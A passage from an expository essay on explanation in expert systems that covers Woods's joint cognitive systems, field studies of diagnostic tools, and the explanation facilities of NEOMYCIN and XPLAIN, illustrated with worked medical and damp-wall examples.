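Assuming that plausibility follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong answers, the suspicious user in the table has the same sensitivity as the poor judge who is inclined to accept, and differs only in criterion. Urging the suspicious user to be more sceptical makes the results worse, because most of the additional answers they reject are right.

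The user and the machine together outperform the machine alone only if the user rejects wrong answers at more than 2⅔ times the rate for right ones. This is because rejecting a right answer loses 0.4 of a case on average, rejecting a wrong one gains 0.6, and there are four times as many right answers. The poor judge who is inclined to accept has a ratio of 2, and the good judge has a ratio of 8.

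An explanation can change either quantity. If it helps users see which answers are wrong, it raises sensitivity. If it only makes the machine seem more competent, users accept more of its answers, right and wrong, and a survey of acceptance would count that as an improvement.

The example assumes that the user does as well on the cases the machine gets wrong as on the others. This may be too generous, because those cases may be hard for everybody. If the good judge could solve only 30% of them, the total would fall from 86.4 to 81.6. Woods similarly describes users who check the machine by solving the problem themselves and comparing answers. He calls that arrangement redundant, as opposed to diverse, and asks which kind makes the whole system more reliable. Engineers ask the same question about backup equipment, since a second pump helps less if whatever stops the first one also stops the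 second.

Woods therefore wanted designers to judge the person and machine together as a joint cognitive system, an idea he had developed with Erik Hollnagel in 1983. The pair should do better than either could alone. He thought the typical computer consultant was unlikely to meet this standard, and that the pair might even do worse than the machine by itself.

His work with Sorkin on automated alarms suggested that people do better to treat a machine's output as evidence, to be weighed with whatever else they know, than as a solution to accept or reject. That evidence quickly loses value if the machine is biased towards or against a particular conclusion, even if it is otherwise good at detecting faults. MYCIN had this kind of bias because it gave extra weight to the dangerous bacterium *Pseudomonas*.

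### Technicians off the expected path

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied these questions with technicians who were diagnosing faults using an expert system. Woods and colleagues later described this style of design as one in which the machine directed the problem-solving through questions and answers, on the premise that it could find the fault by itself if it had the correct data. The technician supplied the data and could think about the fault in parallel, but the dialogue had no place for that thinking.

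The arrangement proved "very brittle in the face of complicating factors", meaning it broke down when a case differed from what the designers had expected. Woods and colleagues say a person and machine must be able to cope with novel situations, special conditions, mistakes in following the machine's instructions, and bugs in the machine. They give no figures for how often such problems occur.

The damp-wall program shows how a small mistake can spread. Suppose the householder is told to scrape the mortar but scrapes some hard modern filler instead, and answers that it does not crumble. The program then has no evidence that the wall is in poor condition, so it drops Rule 1 and moves on to the height of the damp patch. A rule trace would correctly show that the mortar did not crumble, because that is what the householder typed. The mistake would be caught only if the user understood the purpose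 of the question and wondered whether filler counts as mortar.

A passive user, who types answers and waits for the verdict, has little chance of catching such a mistake. An active user can catch it but may still fail to correct it. Woods and colleagues found both problems in earlier studies of nuclear plant operators using paper instructions in real and simulated accidents. Some operators kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed. Others saw that the standard response would not work but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. Taking an active role helps only users who know enough about the equipment.

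A small change can turn a textbook case into a difficult one. When a tube breaks in the steam generator of a certain type of nuclear plant, radiation appears in a part of the plant where there should be none, and the crew can identify the fault quickly. But if a loss of electric power has just cut off the flow that carries radiation to the sensors, that clue is missing, and several other faults fit the remaining signs. Experienced crews took much longer to diagnose this version. An expert system tested only on the textbook version would look excellent, but the test would not show how it handles the harder one.

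Some evidence suggests that people carry out instructions better when they are given reasons. Woods and colleagues cite a 1984 experiment by Smith and Goodman in which people assembled an electrical circuit. Those who had only a list of steps made more errors than those whose instructions also related the steps to the circuit's structure and function. Assembling a circuit isn't the same as checking a diagnosis, but the bare list is much like a rule trace, and the added material is much like a justification.

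People who work with AI systems today also differ in how closely they follow what the machine is doing. *MUSE* (2026) observed 15 people using language-model agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps, on data science problems. Three largely trusted the agent's output, eight scanned its messages selectively, and four carefully examined the intermediate results. A dense stream of raw logs led people to monitor the agent passively and gave them few opportunities to intervene. Experience of programming or building agents made no significant difference to whether users could complete the tasks.

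### Fault diagnosis by telephone

Whalen and Vinkhuyzen (2000), in *Expert systems in (inter)action*, studied support staff who used an expert system to diagnose faults in office document machines over the telephone. The customer can see the machine but may not know what matters, while the staff member hears a description and has to turn it into something the program can use. Here, either of them could make the mistake with the filler.

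Whalen and Vinkhuyzen, like Woods, criticise the ambition to put most or all of the necessary knowledge into the program and leave the user largely to enter data and retrieve information. But they also object to much of the research on human factors, which focuses on how to divide tasks between person and machine. They grant that this question has some use, but argue that it distracts designers from the fundamental differences between human action and machine operation, which an effective tool has to take into account. Woods, by contrast, describes both people and suitably advanced machines as cognitive systems.

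Close observation of call-centre work suggests that "data entry" is a misleading description of it. In *Improvisational choreography in teleservice work*, Whalen, Whalen and Henderson watched sales representatives at a large office-equipment company talk to customers. The representatives improvised constantly to coordinate their use of a variety of tools with each turn of the conversation. These were sales calls, but someone diagnosing a fault by telephone presumably has to do much the same.

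Even so, a company can benefit from a system that leads its staff through a diagnosis. Cheetham (2006), in *Case-Based Reasoning for General Electric Appliance Customer Support*, reports on one that 300 of General Electric's call-takers had used since 1999. It found solutions by comparing a customer's problem with earlier cases. According to the company, it raised the probability of solving a problem over the telephone by 20% and saved $44.5 million between 2000 and 2005 by reducing the cost of visits. Household appliances suit this design because the same faults recur and the company can still send someone to look if the telephone diagnosis fails.

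### What small field studies can show

A field study with a handful of technicians can show that a certain kind of failure happens and how it comes about, but not how often a design fails or whether a different design would do better. The question-and-answer design is based on the assumption that the machine will solve the problem if it gets correct data. A few well-documented cases in which users misread an instruction or the program had a bug are enough to show that designers cannot rely on that assumption.

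*Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context* (Woods, 1994) defends such research against the charge that it solves only local problems. Woods argues that the ways people work with machines follow general patterns, which researchers can find only by learning the details of particular jobs. His case is stronger because people working with automated equipment in several fields commonly asked the same questions: what it was doing, why, what it would do next, and how it had got into its current mode. MYCIN's WHY and HOW commands did not tell users what the program would do next.

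One reason for caution is that Woods took part in much of this research himself. Another is that he concentrated on cockpits, operating theatres and control rooms, where rare failures matter most, and experiments in calmer settings could turn out differently. Allen (1986) tested an expert system that advised inventory managers and found that those who used it improved by 15.1% to 17.73% on a complex problem. This is good evidence that such a system can help its users, but it does not show whether the managers added anything to the machine, which is the comparison Woods cared about.

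### When the machine is better than its user

If a machine outperforms its user, the best arrangement may be to involve the user less. The invented example supports this reply. Suppose the machine improves from 80 right answers in 100 to 95, while the good judge still accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The pair now gets 93.6 cases right, fewer than the machine alone, so the user's filtering can help a weaker machine but make a better one less accurate. The user would have to reject wrong answers at almost 13 times the rate for right ones to be worth including.

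Woods accepts part of this, since he considers an automated decision system reasonable for work in dangerous environments. His point about human specialists also suggests that moving responsibility along with authority could resolve the double bind, because whoever builds or installs the machine would then answer for its decisions.

But a score of 95 is an average over the cases the testers chose, and the good judge may be valuable for the unusual cases they left out. If users can recognise those cases in advance, they could handle them and leave the ordinary ones entirely to the machine. They would not have to inspect every answer, though they would still need enough practice to handle the cases they kept. Designers have no settled method for dividing cases this way. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, wrote that there had been little progress in balancing the roles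 of people and computers, more than 60 years after researchers recognised the problem.

Woods's preferred design leaves the decision with the user. The machine acts more like a member of staff, warning of side effects, pointing out missing preconditions and supplying information the user may have overlooked. Woods based this idea on studies of human advisers, and saw programs that critique a user's own plan as one way to implement it. The design makes sense if the user and the machine each have information the other lacks. Woods thought they usually did, and that designers were almost always wrong to assume an incompetent user.

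That seems right for a technician who has serviced the same equipment for years. The householder with the damp wall is in a weaker position, and might do best to describe the wall carefully and accept the program's conclusion.

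## NEOMYCIN: stating the diagnostic strategy

While Woods wanted to change the user's part in solving the problem, Clancey set out to change the program after finding that nobody had written down the order in which MYCIN did its work.

Clancey had seen the need for this in a session with GUIDON, his tutoring program. A student suggested that the bacterium *Neisseria* might be causing an infection, citing the patient's age, 34. GUIDON replied that the age was not evidence for *Neisseria*, although one of MYCIN's rules linked that bacterium to patients between 15 and 55. GUIDON rejected the student's reason because MYCIN had not yet settled the rule's other conditions. Clancey (1986), in *From GUIDON to NEOMYCIN and HERACLES in Twenty Short Lessons*, calls the exchange a pivotal example. To respond sensibly, the tutor needed the link between age and *Neisseria* as a fact in its own right, and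 a separate account of when a person would think of it.

The rebuilt program was NEOMYCIN. Clancey and Letsinger (1981) explain in *NEOMYCIN* that writing down MYCIN's existing order would not have been enough. MYCIN's users had to suspect meningitis before they consulted it, whereas NEOMYCIN starts from complaints such as headache and fever and has to consider other causes. Working down from the broadest category through every disease would take too long. Physicians usually start in the middle, as when a stiff neck and a headache make them think of meningitis. They then move up to the broad kinds of disease that could be responsible, and afterwards down to specific ones.

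### A teacher's advice

The physicians behind MYCIN's rules often could not explain why a rule was right, but explaining how to go about a diagnosis was easier, at least for a good teacher. In 1980 Clancey and Letsinger began working with Tim Beckett, a Stanford physician known for his teaching. They gave him cases to solve and recorded his classes, in which students diagnosed a classmate pretending to be ill. When students asked whether gargling helped a sore throat, Beckett asked how the answer would help them choose between diagnoses, and suggested a couple of general questions instead. Another time he warned against "leaving out the important things on top", meaning the broad kinds of disease.

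Advice like this hardly mentions medicine, so the researchers could write it down separately from the medical facts. Clancey (1985), in *Acquiring, Representing, and Evaluating a Competence Model of Diagnostic Strategy*, reports that they inferred other parts of the strategy from the order of Beckett's questions. They were confident the strategy was complete mostly because of mathematical reasoning about sets of diseases, which Beckett never mentioned. An explanation of NEOMYCIN's strategy can therefore be accurate about the program without describing how a physician thinks.

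### Tasks and metarules

A *task* in NEOMYCIN is a job the program does, such as testing a hypothesis or following up a new finding. A *metarule* is an if-then rule for carrying out part of a task. Its premise refers to the medical facts and to what has happened so far in the consultation. Its action starts another task, applies a medical rule or asks the user a question. The metarules for some tasks are steps to take in order, while for others they are alternatives that the program tries in order of preference until it achieves the task's goal.

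Hasling, Clancey and Rennels (1983), in *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System*, count 30 tasks and 74 metarules in NEOMYCIN. None of them mentions medicine, whereas Davis's earlier meta-rules for MYCIN named particular bacteria. NEOMYCIN stores its medical knowledge separately, as relations such as "meningitis is a kind of infection", "surgery includes neurosurgery" and "severity is a characterising feature of headache". In Clancey's framework, these relations are the structure used to find the facts that a strategy needs.

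The example patient, Mary, is 42 and has a headache, a stiff neck and nausea. Once the user has entered these complaints, the program asks how many days the headache has lasted. Its next question comes from a metarule that can be paraphrased as "if you can ask for a characterising feature of the finding you are considering, ask for it". The program applies it like this:

1. The finding under consideration is Mary's headache.
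2. The program searches its medical facts for a characterising feature of headache and finds severity.
3. Severity is something it can ask the user about, so the premise holds.
4. The action is to find out the severity, and the program asks how bad the headache is on a scale from 0 to 4.

The same metarule would serve for a cough if somebody had recorded the characterising features of coughs.

One metarule can also replace many ordinary rules. MYCIN's rule writers had to make sure, separately for each pair of findings, that the program asked about the general one first, such as surgery before neurosurgery. Clancey (1983), in *The Advantages of Abstract Control Knowledge in Expert System Design*, gives a metarule that covers every such pair: if a finding belongs to a broader class and that class is absent, conclude that the finding is absent too. Surgery includes both neurosurgery and heart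 surgery, so answering "no" to surgery rules out both. To add another kind of surgery, a rule writer only has to record that it is a kind of surgery.

The damp-wall program could use the same method. Its builder might add the metarule "ask first for whatever is easiest to find out" and record that measuring a height is easier than scraping mortar. The program would then ask about the height first, and if the householder typed "why are you asking me this now?", it could truthfully answer that the height is easier to find out.

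Clancey accepted that some fields might not suit this approach. Interpreting signals, for example, may depend more on recognising patterns than on following steps. People also learn some procedures case by case, and nobody can say why they work.

### What the program told Mary's physician

If the user types WHY when asked about severity, NEOMYCIN replies that it is trying to characterise the data just obtained and develop the differential (a physician's list of possible diagnoses). It adds that headache severity is a characterising feature of headache. The first part of the reply is the purpose of the current task, and the second is the premise of the metarule with Mary's details filled in. A second WHY moves the explanation up to the task of considering recent findings thoroughly, and a third to the task of collecting the patient's main complaints.

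Typing ABSTRACT produces the same explanation without Mary's details: there is a fact the program can request that is a characterising feature of the recent finding. The wording is clumsy, but a student could apply it to the next patient. Hasling and colleagues thought the concrete version made more sense during a consultation.

They also reproduce a MYCIN consultation about a patient called Mary, which allows a comparison between questions about her background.

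| Question | Answer to WHY, shortened |
|---|---|
| MYCIN: does Mary live in a crowded environment? | She has bacterial meningitis, and no organisms were visible in the sample. If she does live in a crowded environment, there is weak evidence (0.2) for *Neisseria meningitidis*. |
| NEOMYCIN: has Mary been in hospital recently? | The program is rounding out the picture by looking into her medical history. Some general questions that could help are still unasked. |
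| NEOMYCIN: does Mary have a fever? | The program is trying to decide whether she has an infection. Fever is strongly associated with infection. |

MYCIN's answer explains what a "yes" would change, but not why the program asked about crowding at that point. NEOMYCIN's answer about the hospital places the question in a plan, but it would fit almost any general question and doesn't say what a recent hospital stay would suggest. The answer about fever is the best of the three because it includes both the hypothesis and the evidence. Users could also ask NEOMYCIN which hypotheses it was considering and what evidence supported them.

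None of these answers explains why crowding or fever is relevant to the disease. Clancey had chosen to focus on strategy and structure, which he expected to be limited enough to cover thoroughly. When he interviewed physicians, he steered them away from what he called "the bottomless pit of support explanations".

HOW works in the other direction and lists what the program has done to carry out a task. At question 17, about the hospital stay, one HOW answer describes the whole diagnosis in three stages. The program has formed a general idea of the problem, then confirmed and refined its list of diagnoses with specific questions, and is now gathering the remaining information. This is probably the most readable explanation in the consultation, and MYCIN could not have produced it.

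The program answers another HOW question, about how it is deciding whether Mary has tuberculosis, in eight lines. Four of them state that it thoroughly considered, or will next thoroughly consider, recent findings. Still, the answer covers what the program will do next, which Woods found people working with automated equipment commonly wanted to know.

### Hidden steps and unwanted ones

Hasling and colleagues found that NEOMYCIN could explain its strategy only if the tasks and metarules contained all of it. At first, the program still used two pieces of ordinary code from MYCIN, one for obtaining new data and one for applying rules. Both contained decisions, such as whether to ask the user for a fact or try to infer it. The explanation facility could not describe those decisions, so the builders rewrote both pieces as tasks and metarules.

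This made the record more accurate but also gave the program more to report. For instance, it could now explain that it was asking a question because it could not infer the answer from its rules. Hasling and colleagues considered such reasons uninformative for most users, who needed to know the higher-level task.

The repetitive answer about tuberculosis has a similar cause. The builders wanted to use explanations for debugging, so they had the program report every task and metarule to every user. Only the vocabulary changed with the reader. Users identified themselves at the start as experts in either medicine or the system. A medical expert would read that fever "is strongly associated with" infection, where a system expert would read "triggers".

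According to Clancey, a later version left out tasks that were only about applying medical rules and mentioned those that changed the program's focus, for instance by moving from a list of hypotheses to a single one. He thought this worked well. It is a sensible way to shorten an explanation, but it selects steps by their place in the program's reasoning, so a student and a specialist would still get the same steps.

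The builders also hadn't recorded the reasons for the metarules' order, which was MYCIN's problem at a higher level. NEOMYCIN could display that it considered common causes and serious ones, but not why that was a good idea. Clancey worked out many of the reasons on paper. Some orderings helped the program reach a correct diagnosis, some reduced the number of questions it asked, and others spared a human diagnostician mental effort. The order of one group of metarules, used when the program has too little information, was arbitrary.

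### How much testing this rests on

Hasling and colleagues report one finding about readers, which is that "trials" showed people had to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate explanations of strategy. They give this one sentence and do not say who took part, how many there were or what they did. The finding is plausible, since someone who has never heard of a differential would not understand "develop the differential".

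Clancey's own experience suggests that knowing the diagnostic strategy can help a reader who lacks medical knowledge work out what to ask. When Beckett gave him cases, he often didn't know enough medicine to carry out the procedure, but he knew from it that he should consider the common and the serious causes of a disease, and could ask what they were. This is useful to a student with a teacher at hand, but would be less useful to a physician alone with the program unless it also explained the medicine.

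Clancey's 1985 evaluation of NEOMYCIN contains no completed formal experiments. On ten cases from an earlier evaluation of MYCIN, NEOMYCIN reached conclusions reasonably close to MYCIN's. A prototype of the explanation facility produced wording "apparently close to" the expert's. Clancey hoped to test whether the model could predict when a teacher would interrupt a student and what the teacher would say. He had transcripts of six classroom cases, but needed more in the area of medicine that NEOMYCIN covered.

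Those transcripts did reveal a gap in NEOMYCIN. Ten of the teacher's 30 interruptions gave practical advice about talking to patients, such as rephrasing a question or cross-checking an answer. NEOMYCIN had no strategy for this because it assumed that whoever supplied the facts understood its terms and was always reliable. The call-centre staff in Whalen and Vinkhuyzen's study could not have assumed that about their customers.

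NEOMYCIN is good evidence that a program can make diagnoses by following a general strategy and then describe that strategy accurately. Its builders could establish this by running the program. They did not show that physicians made better decisions after reading the descriptions, or that students learned more from them than from MYCIN's rules.

### Clancey's second thoughts

By 1993 Clancey still stood by his framework, but he and some of his colleagues had changed their minds about what an explanation was for. In *Guidon-Manage Revisited*, Clancey (1993) recalls that until the late 1980s nearly all researchers on tutoring programs agreed about the nature of human knowledge. Theories of "situated cognition", which treat knowledge as inseparable from the settings in which people use it, then threw the field into confusion.

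In his reassessment of the MYCIN analysis, Clancey argues that people can find any number of reasons for or against a rule, depending on the circumstances in which they use it. He therefore prefers the term "design rationale". A good design rationale would record how the previous version of a rule failed in use. For the damp-wall rule about patches more than a metre up, it might note that an earlier version set the limit at half a metre and led people to repair sound walls. If the rule later failed, its users would know what its author had been trying to avoid and could decide whether that still mattered.

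He had also come to see a drawback to making everything explicit. "Ask a general question before a specific one" is good advice mainly when time is short and the specific finding is rare. Writing those conditions into the metarule would allow a fuller explanation, but the program would then need data on how common each finding was and whether the physician was in a hurry. It would also stop applying the advice in other situations where it might have helped.

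Clancey was harshest about how he had pictured the user. He had thought of the program as an all-knowing expert, so he had not considered explanation as a negotiation in which both sides work out what the problem is. He cites a study of radio advice programmes in which callers and experts do this. He also had not considered that users already had ways of describing their own work. He now thought that a knowledge base could belong to its users, both experts and non-experts, who would maintain it together.

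On this view, medical students need to learn NEOMYCIN's classification of diseases and also why physicians classify diseases at all, where they disagree, and when the categories mislead. For example, NEOMYCIN does not distinguish between types of viral meningitis, because physicians treat them all the same way. A student who saw only the classification might conclude that there is just one type.

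The same criticism applies to Mary's consultation. Her physician can type WHY repeatedly and get an accurate answer each time. But none of the commands that Hasling and colleagues describe would let the physician object that a question was irrelevant, or tell the program which part of its answer was already familiar.

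## XPLAIN: recording why the program was built as it was

NEOMYCIN could describe its diagnostic plan, but Clancey had deliberately left out the medical reasons that make a rule correct. William Swartout, then at M.I.T., was working on those reasons during the same years. In *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, Swartout (1981) argued that they are lost when the program is written. The programmer uses medical knowledge to decide what the program should do, but leaves that knowledge out of the code because the program runs just as well without it. Similarly, a cook can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing why it calls for baking powder.

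This diagnosis implies that the best time to collect the reasons is while someone is writing the program. Clancey had gone back to the people who wrote MYCIN's rules only afterwards. Swartout instead had another program write the expert system and record how it did so.

### What the Digitalis Therapy Advisor left out

Digitalis is a group of drugs that strengthen and steady the heartbeat. It is difficult to prescribe because a toxic dose is not much larger than a useful one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are far more sensitive than others. Pauker, Silverman and Gorry built the Digitalis Therapy Advisor at M.I.T. to help physicians choose the dose. The program reduced the dose for patients with conditions that increase sensitivity. After the patient took the drug, the physician consulted the program again, and it adjusted the dose according to the drug's good and bad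 effects.

In 1977 Swartout gave the program an explanation facility that translated its code into English, much as MYCIN translated its rules. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) reproduces the program's account of a patient with myxedema, a disease caused by an underactive thyroid. The program reported that it had added myxedema to the "present and correctable conditions", removed it from the "degradable conditions", set the "factor of reduction due to myxedema" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the "reasons of reduction". Three of these steps are bookkeeping. Setting the factor to 0.67 cuts the dose by a third, but the explanation never states this outright.

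The answers to "why?" were little better. When a user asked why the program needed the blood calcium level, it displayed that its top goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking sensitivity due to calcium. This did not explain what calcium has to do with digitalis, so it would not help a physician who did not already know.

In the spring of 1979 Swartout had medical students and fellows run the program and ask questions aloud, which he answered himself. One question was how the program had calculated a target that seemed low, and this could have been answered by translating the code. Another was why the program recommended temporarily reducing the dose. Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can increase sensitivity to digitalis. The explanation facility could not have given that answer. Somebody also asked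 whether kidney function that was abnormal but unchanging counted as "stable". XPLAIN would not address that type of question either.

A simpler remedy would have been to write the reasons as ordinary text and attach them to the code, as MYCIN's builders could do with their rules. But a programmer can change the code and forget to update the text, which then no longer describes what the program does. Somebody also has to foresee every question, which Swartout thought nearly impossible for a large system.

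### How XPLAIN writes a program

XPLAIN keeps medical facts in a *domain model*, a network of causes and effects. For example, too much digitalis increases the heart's "automaticity", the tendency of other parts of the heart to take over from its natural pacemaker. Low potassium and high calcium in the blood also increase it. Increased automaticity can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heartbeat. The model contains no advice about what to do. Swartout compares it to what medical students learn in class during their first two years.

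Students spend the next two years learning procedures by watching experienced physicians. XPLAIN stores this "how to" knowledge as *domain principles*. A simplified version of the principle for anticipating a drug's toxic effects has three parts:

- The **goal** is to anticipate the toxicity of a drug.
- The **domain rationale** describes what to look for, which is any finding that can cause the same dangerous change as too much of the drug.
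- The **prototype method** is to reduce the dose if the patient has the finding, and otherwise to maintain it.

The principle does not mention digitalis or potassium, so it could also serve for other drugs if somebody supplied the facts about them.

An automatic programmer called the Writer combines the facts and principles into an expert system. It starts from a very general goal, "administer digitalis", and breaks it down into more specific ones. When it reaches the goal of anticipating digitalis toxicity, it works like this:

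1. It looks for a principle with a matching goal and finds the one above.
2. It searches the domain model for findings that fit the rationale. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, because either can lead to ventricular fibrillation, as can too much digitalis.
3. It makes a copy of the method for each finding. One copy reduces the dose of digitalis for low potassium, and the other reduces it for high calcium.
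4. It treats the steps in these copies as new goals, such as determining whether potassium is low, and continues until it reaches built-in operations such as multiplication.

A patient may have both low potassium and high calcium, so the Writer must determine whether to reduce the dose once or twice. Another principle permits two reductions if neither finding causes the other and having both is worse than having one. If one finding caused the other, reducing the dose for both would count the same danger twice. The principle also requires each reduction to multiply the dose by a constant, because repeated subtraction could produce a negative dose. In one of Swartout's examples, the program adjusts for high calcium by multiplying a dose of 0.25 by 0.8 to give 0.20.

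The Writer does all this before any physician uses the program. It produces a *refinement structure*, a tree of goals with "administer digitalis" at the top and the program's basic operations at the bottom. XPLAIN also saves the facts that matched each rationale.

### From a question about potassium to its justification

Suppose the finished program asks for the patient's potassium level, and the physician types "why?" XPLAIN puts its answer together in stages:

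1. It finds the step that the program is carrying out, moving up past any steps that would interest only a programmer.
2. It states the goal above that step, which is to anticipate digitalis toxicity.
3. It finds the principle that put the step into the program and translates the rationale into English, with the matching facts filled in. Low potassium increases automaticity, which may cause ventricular fibrillation, and increased digitalis also increases automaticity.
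4. It states the step itself, which is to reduce the dose if potassium is low.

If the physician then asks why the program needs the calcium level, XPLAIN gives a shorter answer. It leaves out the explanation of fibrillation, which it has just given, and explains that it treats high calcium the same way as low potassium.

To hide bookkeeping steps like those that cluttered the myxedema explanation, whoever writes a principle labels them as of interest only to programmers. Every copy of the method inherits the labels, and someone maintaining the program can choose to see the hidden steps. Swartout left open how the system should decide which version of an explanation a user needs.

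XPLAIN can also explain a principle in general terms. It can state that it looks for findings that cause the same dangerous changes as increased digitalis, and then list high calcium, low potassium and damage to the heart muscle. The old program listed six sensitivities without explaining why they counted as sensitivities. One was hypoxemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood, which XPLAIN's domain model did not yet include. A physician whose patient had hypoxemia could see that it was missing from XPLAIN's list and use the principle to judge whether it belonged there.

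### Explainable Expert Systems

Swartout continued this work at the University of Southern California in the Explainable Expert Systems project. In *Explainable Expert Systems*, Paris identifies three flaws in the expert systems of the time: their rules mixed different kinds of knowledge, nobody had recorded how the systems were designed, and their explanations could not continue as a dialogue. XPLAIN had addressed the first two. The new project gave the Writer more ways to reason, and Johanna Moore worked on letting users ask follow-up questions.

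XPLAIN's Writer needed a principle whose goal matched the one it was working on. If the new Writer found no match, it could restate the goal using definitions in the domain model. Paris illustrates this with the Program Enhancement Advisor, which suggests improvements to programs written in Lisp. Suppose a user wants to make a program easier to maintain. The Writer has no plan for "apply changes that enhance maintainability", but the domain model defines these as changes that replace one construct with another of more general use. The restated goal leads to specific changes, such as replacing the command *setq*, which assigns a value to a simple variable, with *setf*, which can also assign values to other storage locations. The Writer records the restatement, so the Advisor can later justify its recommendation by explaining that *setf* is more general.

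The project's criteria for a good explanation facility appear in a list of nine by Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*. Fidelity, which they trace to Swartout, comes first. They argue that users cannot trust an explanation without it, so the facility must generate its text from the same knowledge that the system uses to solve problems. Five more of the criteria affect what the user reads:

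- **Knowledge from multiple sources:** the facility can draw on definitions, facts, problem-solving methods and the record of the case.
- **Naturalness:** explanations are coherent and follow the patterns people use.
- **Responsiveness:** users can ask follow-up questions or get another explanation if the first one fails.
- **Flexibility:** the facility has several ways to answer the same question.
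- **Sensitivity:** answers take account of the user's knowledge and goals, the problem at hand and the conversation so far.

The remaining three mainly benefit the builders. Builders should be able to add new types of question and move the facility to another subject, and the facility should learn from experience. Moore and Paris derived the list from studies of how people explain things and from building such systems. The list does not include a test of whether users make better decisions.

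Fidelity also means something slightly different for XPLAIN than for MYCIN. A MYCIN trace accurately describes the consultation in progress, whereas XPLAIN's account of automaticity accurately describes how the Writer produced the code. The finished program does not reason about automaticity when it calculates a dose.

Swartout was willing to consider explanations that were less faithful to the program's reasoning if they helped with teaching. An early version of the Digitalis Advisor reduced the dose by a fixed amount when potassium fell below a threshold, while the latest version based the reduction on how low the potassium was. He suggested that a future system might present the simpler, fixed rule first, as a "white lie", and then correct it. XPLAIN did not do this, but other researchers later built explanations that departed much further from the program's reasoning.

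### A lighter remedy

Some of XPLAIN's benefits do not require an automatic programmer. Wallis and Shortliffe, in *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, describe a prototype in which the builder enters causal rules and scores each concept for complexity and importance. Users rate their own expertise from 1 to 10. The program mentions concepts whose complexity is between the user's rating and two points above it. It also mentions any concept whose importance is at least two points above the rating, and always includes both ends of the causal chain.

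Their example is a simplified account of how overactive parathyroid glands cause kidney stones:

| Concept | Complexity | Importance | Mentioned at expertise 3 | Mentioned at expertise 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overactive parathyroid glands | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Raised cyclic-AMP, a chemical messenger | 9 | 1 | No | No |
| More active osteoclasts, the cells that break down bone | 8 | 1 | No | Yes |
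| Bone breakdown | 6 | 3 | No | Yes |
| High calcium in the blood | 3 | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| High calcium in the urine | 7 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Calcium-based kidney stones | 2 | 3 | No | No |
| Kidney stones | 1 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

The less expert user reads only that the overactive glands raise blood calcium, which causes stones. For the more expert user, blood calcium would be too simple to mention, but the explanation includes it because it is important. Either user can ask for more detail, which raises the upper limit on complexity by two points.

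The program also treats reasoning from an effect back to its cause differently from reasoning forwards. For instance, bilirubin in the fluid around a fetus suggests that the fetus's red blood cells are breaking down. The program explains how the breakdown would put bilirubin there, then lists other possible causes, such as the mother's blood entering the fluid after an injury. A physician can try to rule these out before accepting the conclusion.

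The scores are a weakness, since the builder has to assign them by hand and a single rating treats the user as equally expert in everything. Wallis and Shortliffe suggest separate ratings for different areas but did not focus on them. They also report that users seldom used a MYCIN option that gave a summary if they typed a number after WHY. Users may be more willing to set their expertise once, but no trial of the prototype tested this. The prototype's sample dialogues explain how one condition leads to another, whereas XPLAIN also connects the causes to a decision about treatment.

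### The cost of recording the reasons

Swartout had planned to write the record of a program's development by hand, because he thought automatic programming would be too hard. He found that most of the effort went into representing the facts and principles, and that getting the Writer to use them was then relatively easy. He suspected there was no easier way to produce explanations based on an understanding of the program. Working backwards from finished code would require much the same knowledge, and the code might fit more than one interpretation.

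But Swartout set aside several standard problems in automatic programming, including how to choose between implementations and how to recover from dead ends. XPLAIN wrote the parts of the Digitalis Advisor that anticipate and assess toxicity, but not the parts that judge whether the drug is helping or model how the body gets rid of it. Swartout expected no major conceptual difficulty in adding them. Builders could write such parts by hand, but XPLAIN could then only translate that code into English, as the old program had.

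Nobody had shown how much work it would take to write a system with MYCIN's range in this way. The later project doesn't settle the question, because its expert systems were, in Paris's words, "demonstration-size". They included prototypes for diagnosing faults in computer networks and for assisting cardiologists in intensive care.

The extra work exposed a medical error. The old program had treated myxedema as a sensitivity, like high calcium, but myxedema did not meet the principle's condition for combining dose reductions. Swartout checked the medical literature and found that myxedema slows the removal of digitalis through the kidneys, so the drug accumulates, but does not make the patient more sensitive to it. The old program's explanations had accurately reported the dose reduction for myxedema but gave no reason for it that a reader could check.

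XPLAIN still cannot explain everything a physician might want to know. The developer supplies any numerical constants it needs, so it cannot give a medical reason for them. In Swartout's examples, the old program multiplies the dose by 0.75 when calcium is above 10, while the new one multiplies it by 0.8 when calcium is above 11. XPLAIN can explain why high calcium calls for a lower dose, but not why the dose should be 20% lower.

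It also could not explain how much its advice mattered. Swartout imagines the program recommending, at 11 p.m., that the patient receive digitalis in three hours. The patient would have to be woken at 2 a.m., although a few hours make little difference because the drug is so long-lasting. A physician deciding whether to follow the recommendation needs to know that, but the causal account of toxicity does not include it.

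### Whether a recorded reason is a good one

There is no good evidence that XPLAIN's justifications improved anyone's decisions. The 1979 sessions, which used the old program with Swartout supplying the answers, show that some users wanted justifications. Swartout claimed that XPLAIN's explanations were superior because he compared them with the old ones. The new ones are certainly easier to follow, but a clearer reason could also make users more willing to accept bad advice.

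The damp-wall program from earlier shows how this might happen. Suppose an automatic programmer derives the program's rule about height from the recorded fact that ground water seldom rises above a metre. Nobody could then enter the rule backwards by mistake. But if the builder records the limit as three metres, the rule will use three metres, and the program will give the householder the false fact as its reason, with no sign that it is wrong.

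A justification from XPLAIN is therefore stronger than a note written afterwards, because the program follows from the recorded facts and principles. The justification does not show that those facts and principles are true, or why Pauker, Silverman and Gorry designed the original program as they did. Swartout rebuilt parts of that program, and the recorded reasons belong to his version, which differed from the original on myxedema.

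A programmer may accept the facts behind a recommendation but dispute the principle. Paris concedes, for example, that some programmers would deny that replacing *setq* with *setf* makes a program easier to maintain. The Advisor cannot settle this disagreement, because its domain model defines a more general construct as more maintainable. But the justification shows that definition, so a programmer who thinks it is wrong has grounds for rejecting the recommendation.

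## Radio callers and computer help desks: explanation as dialogue

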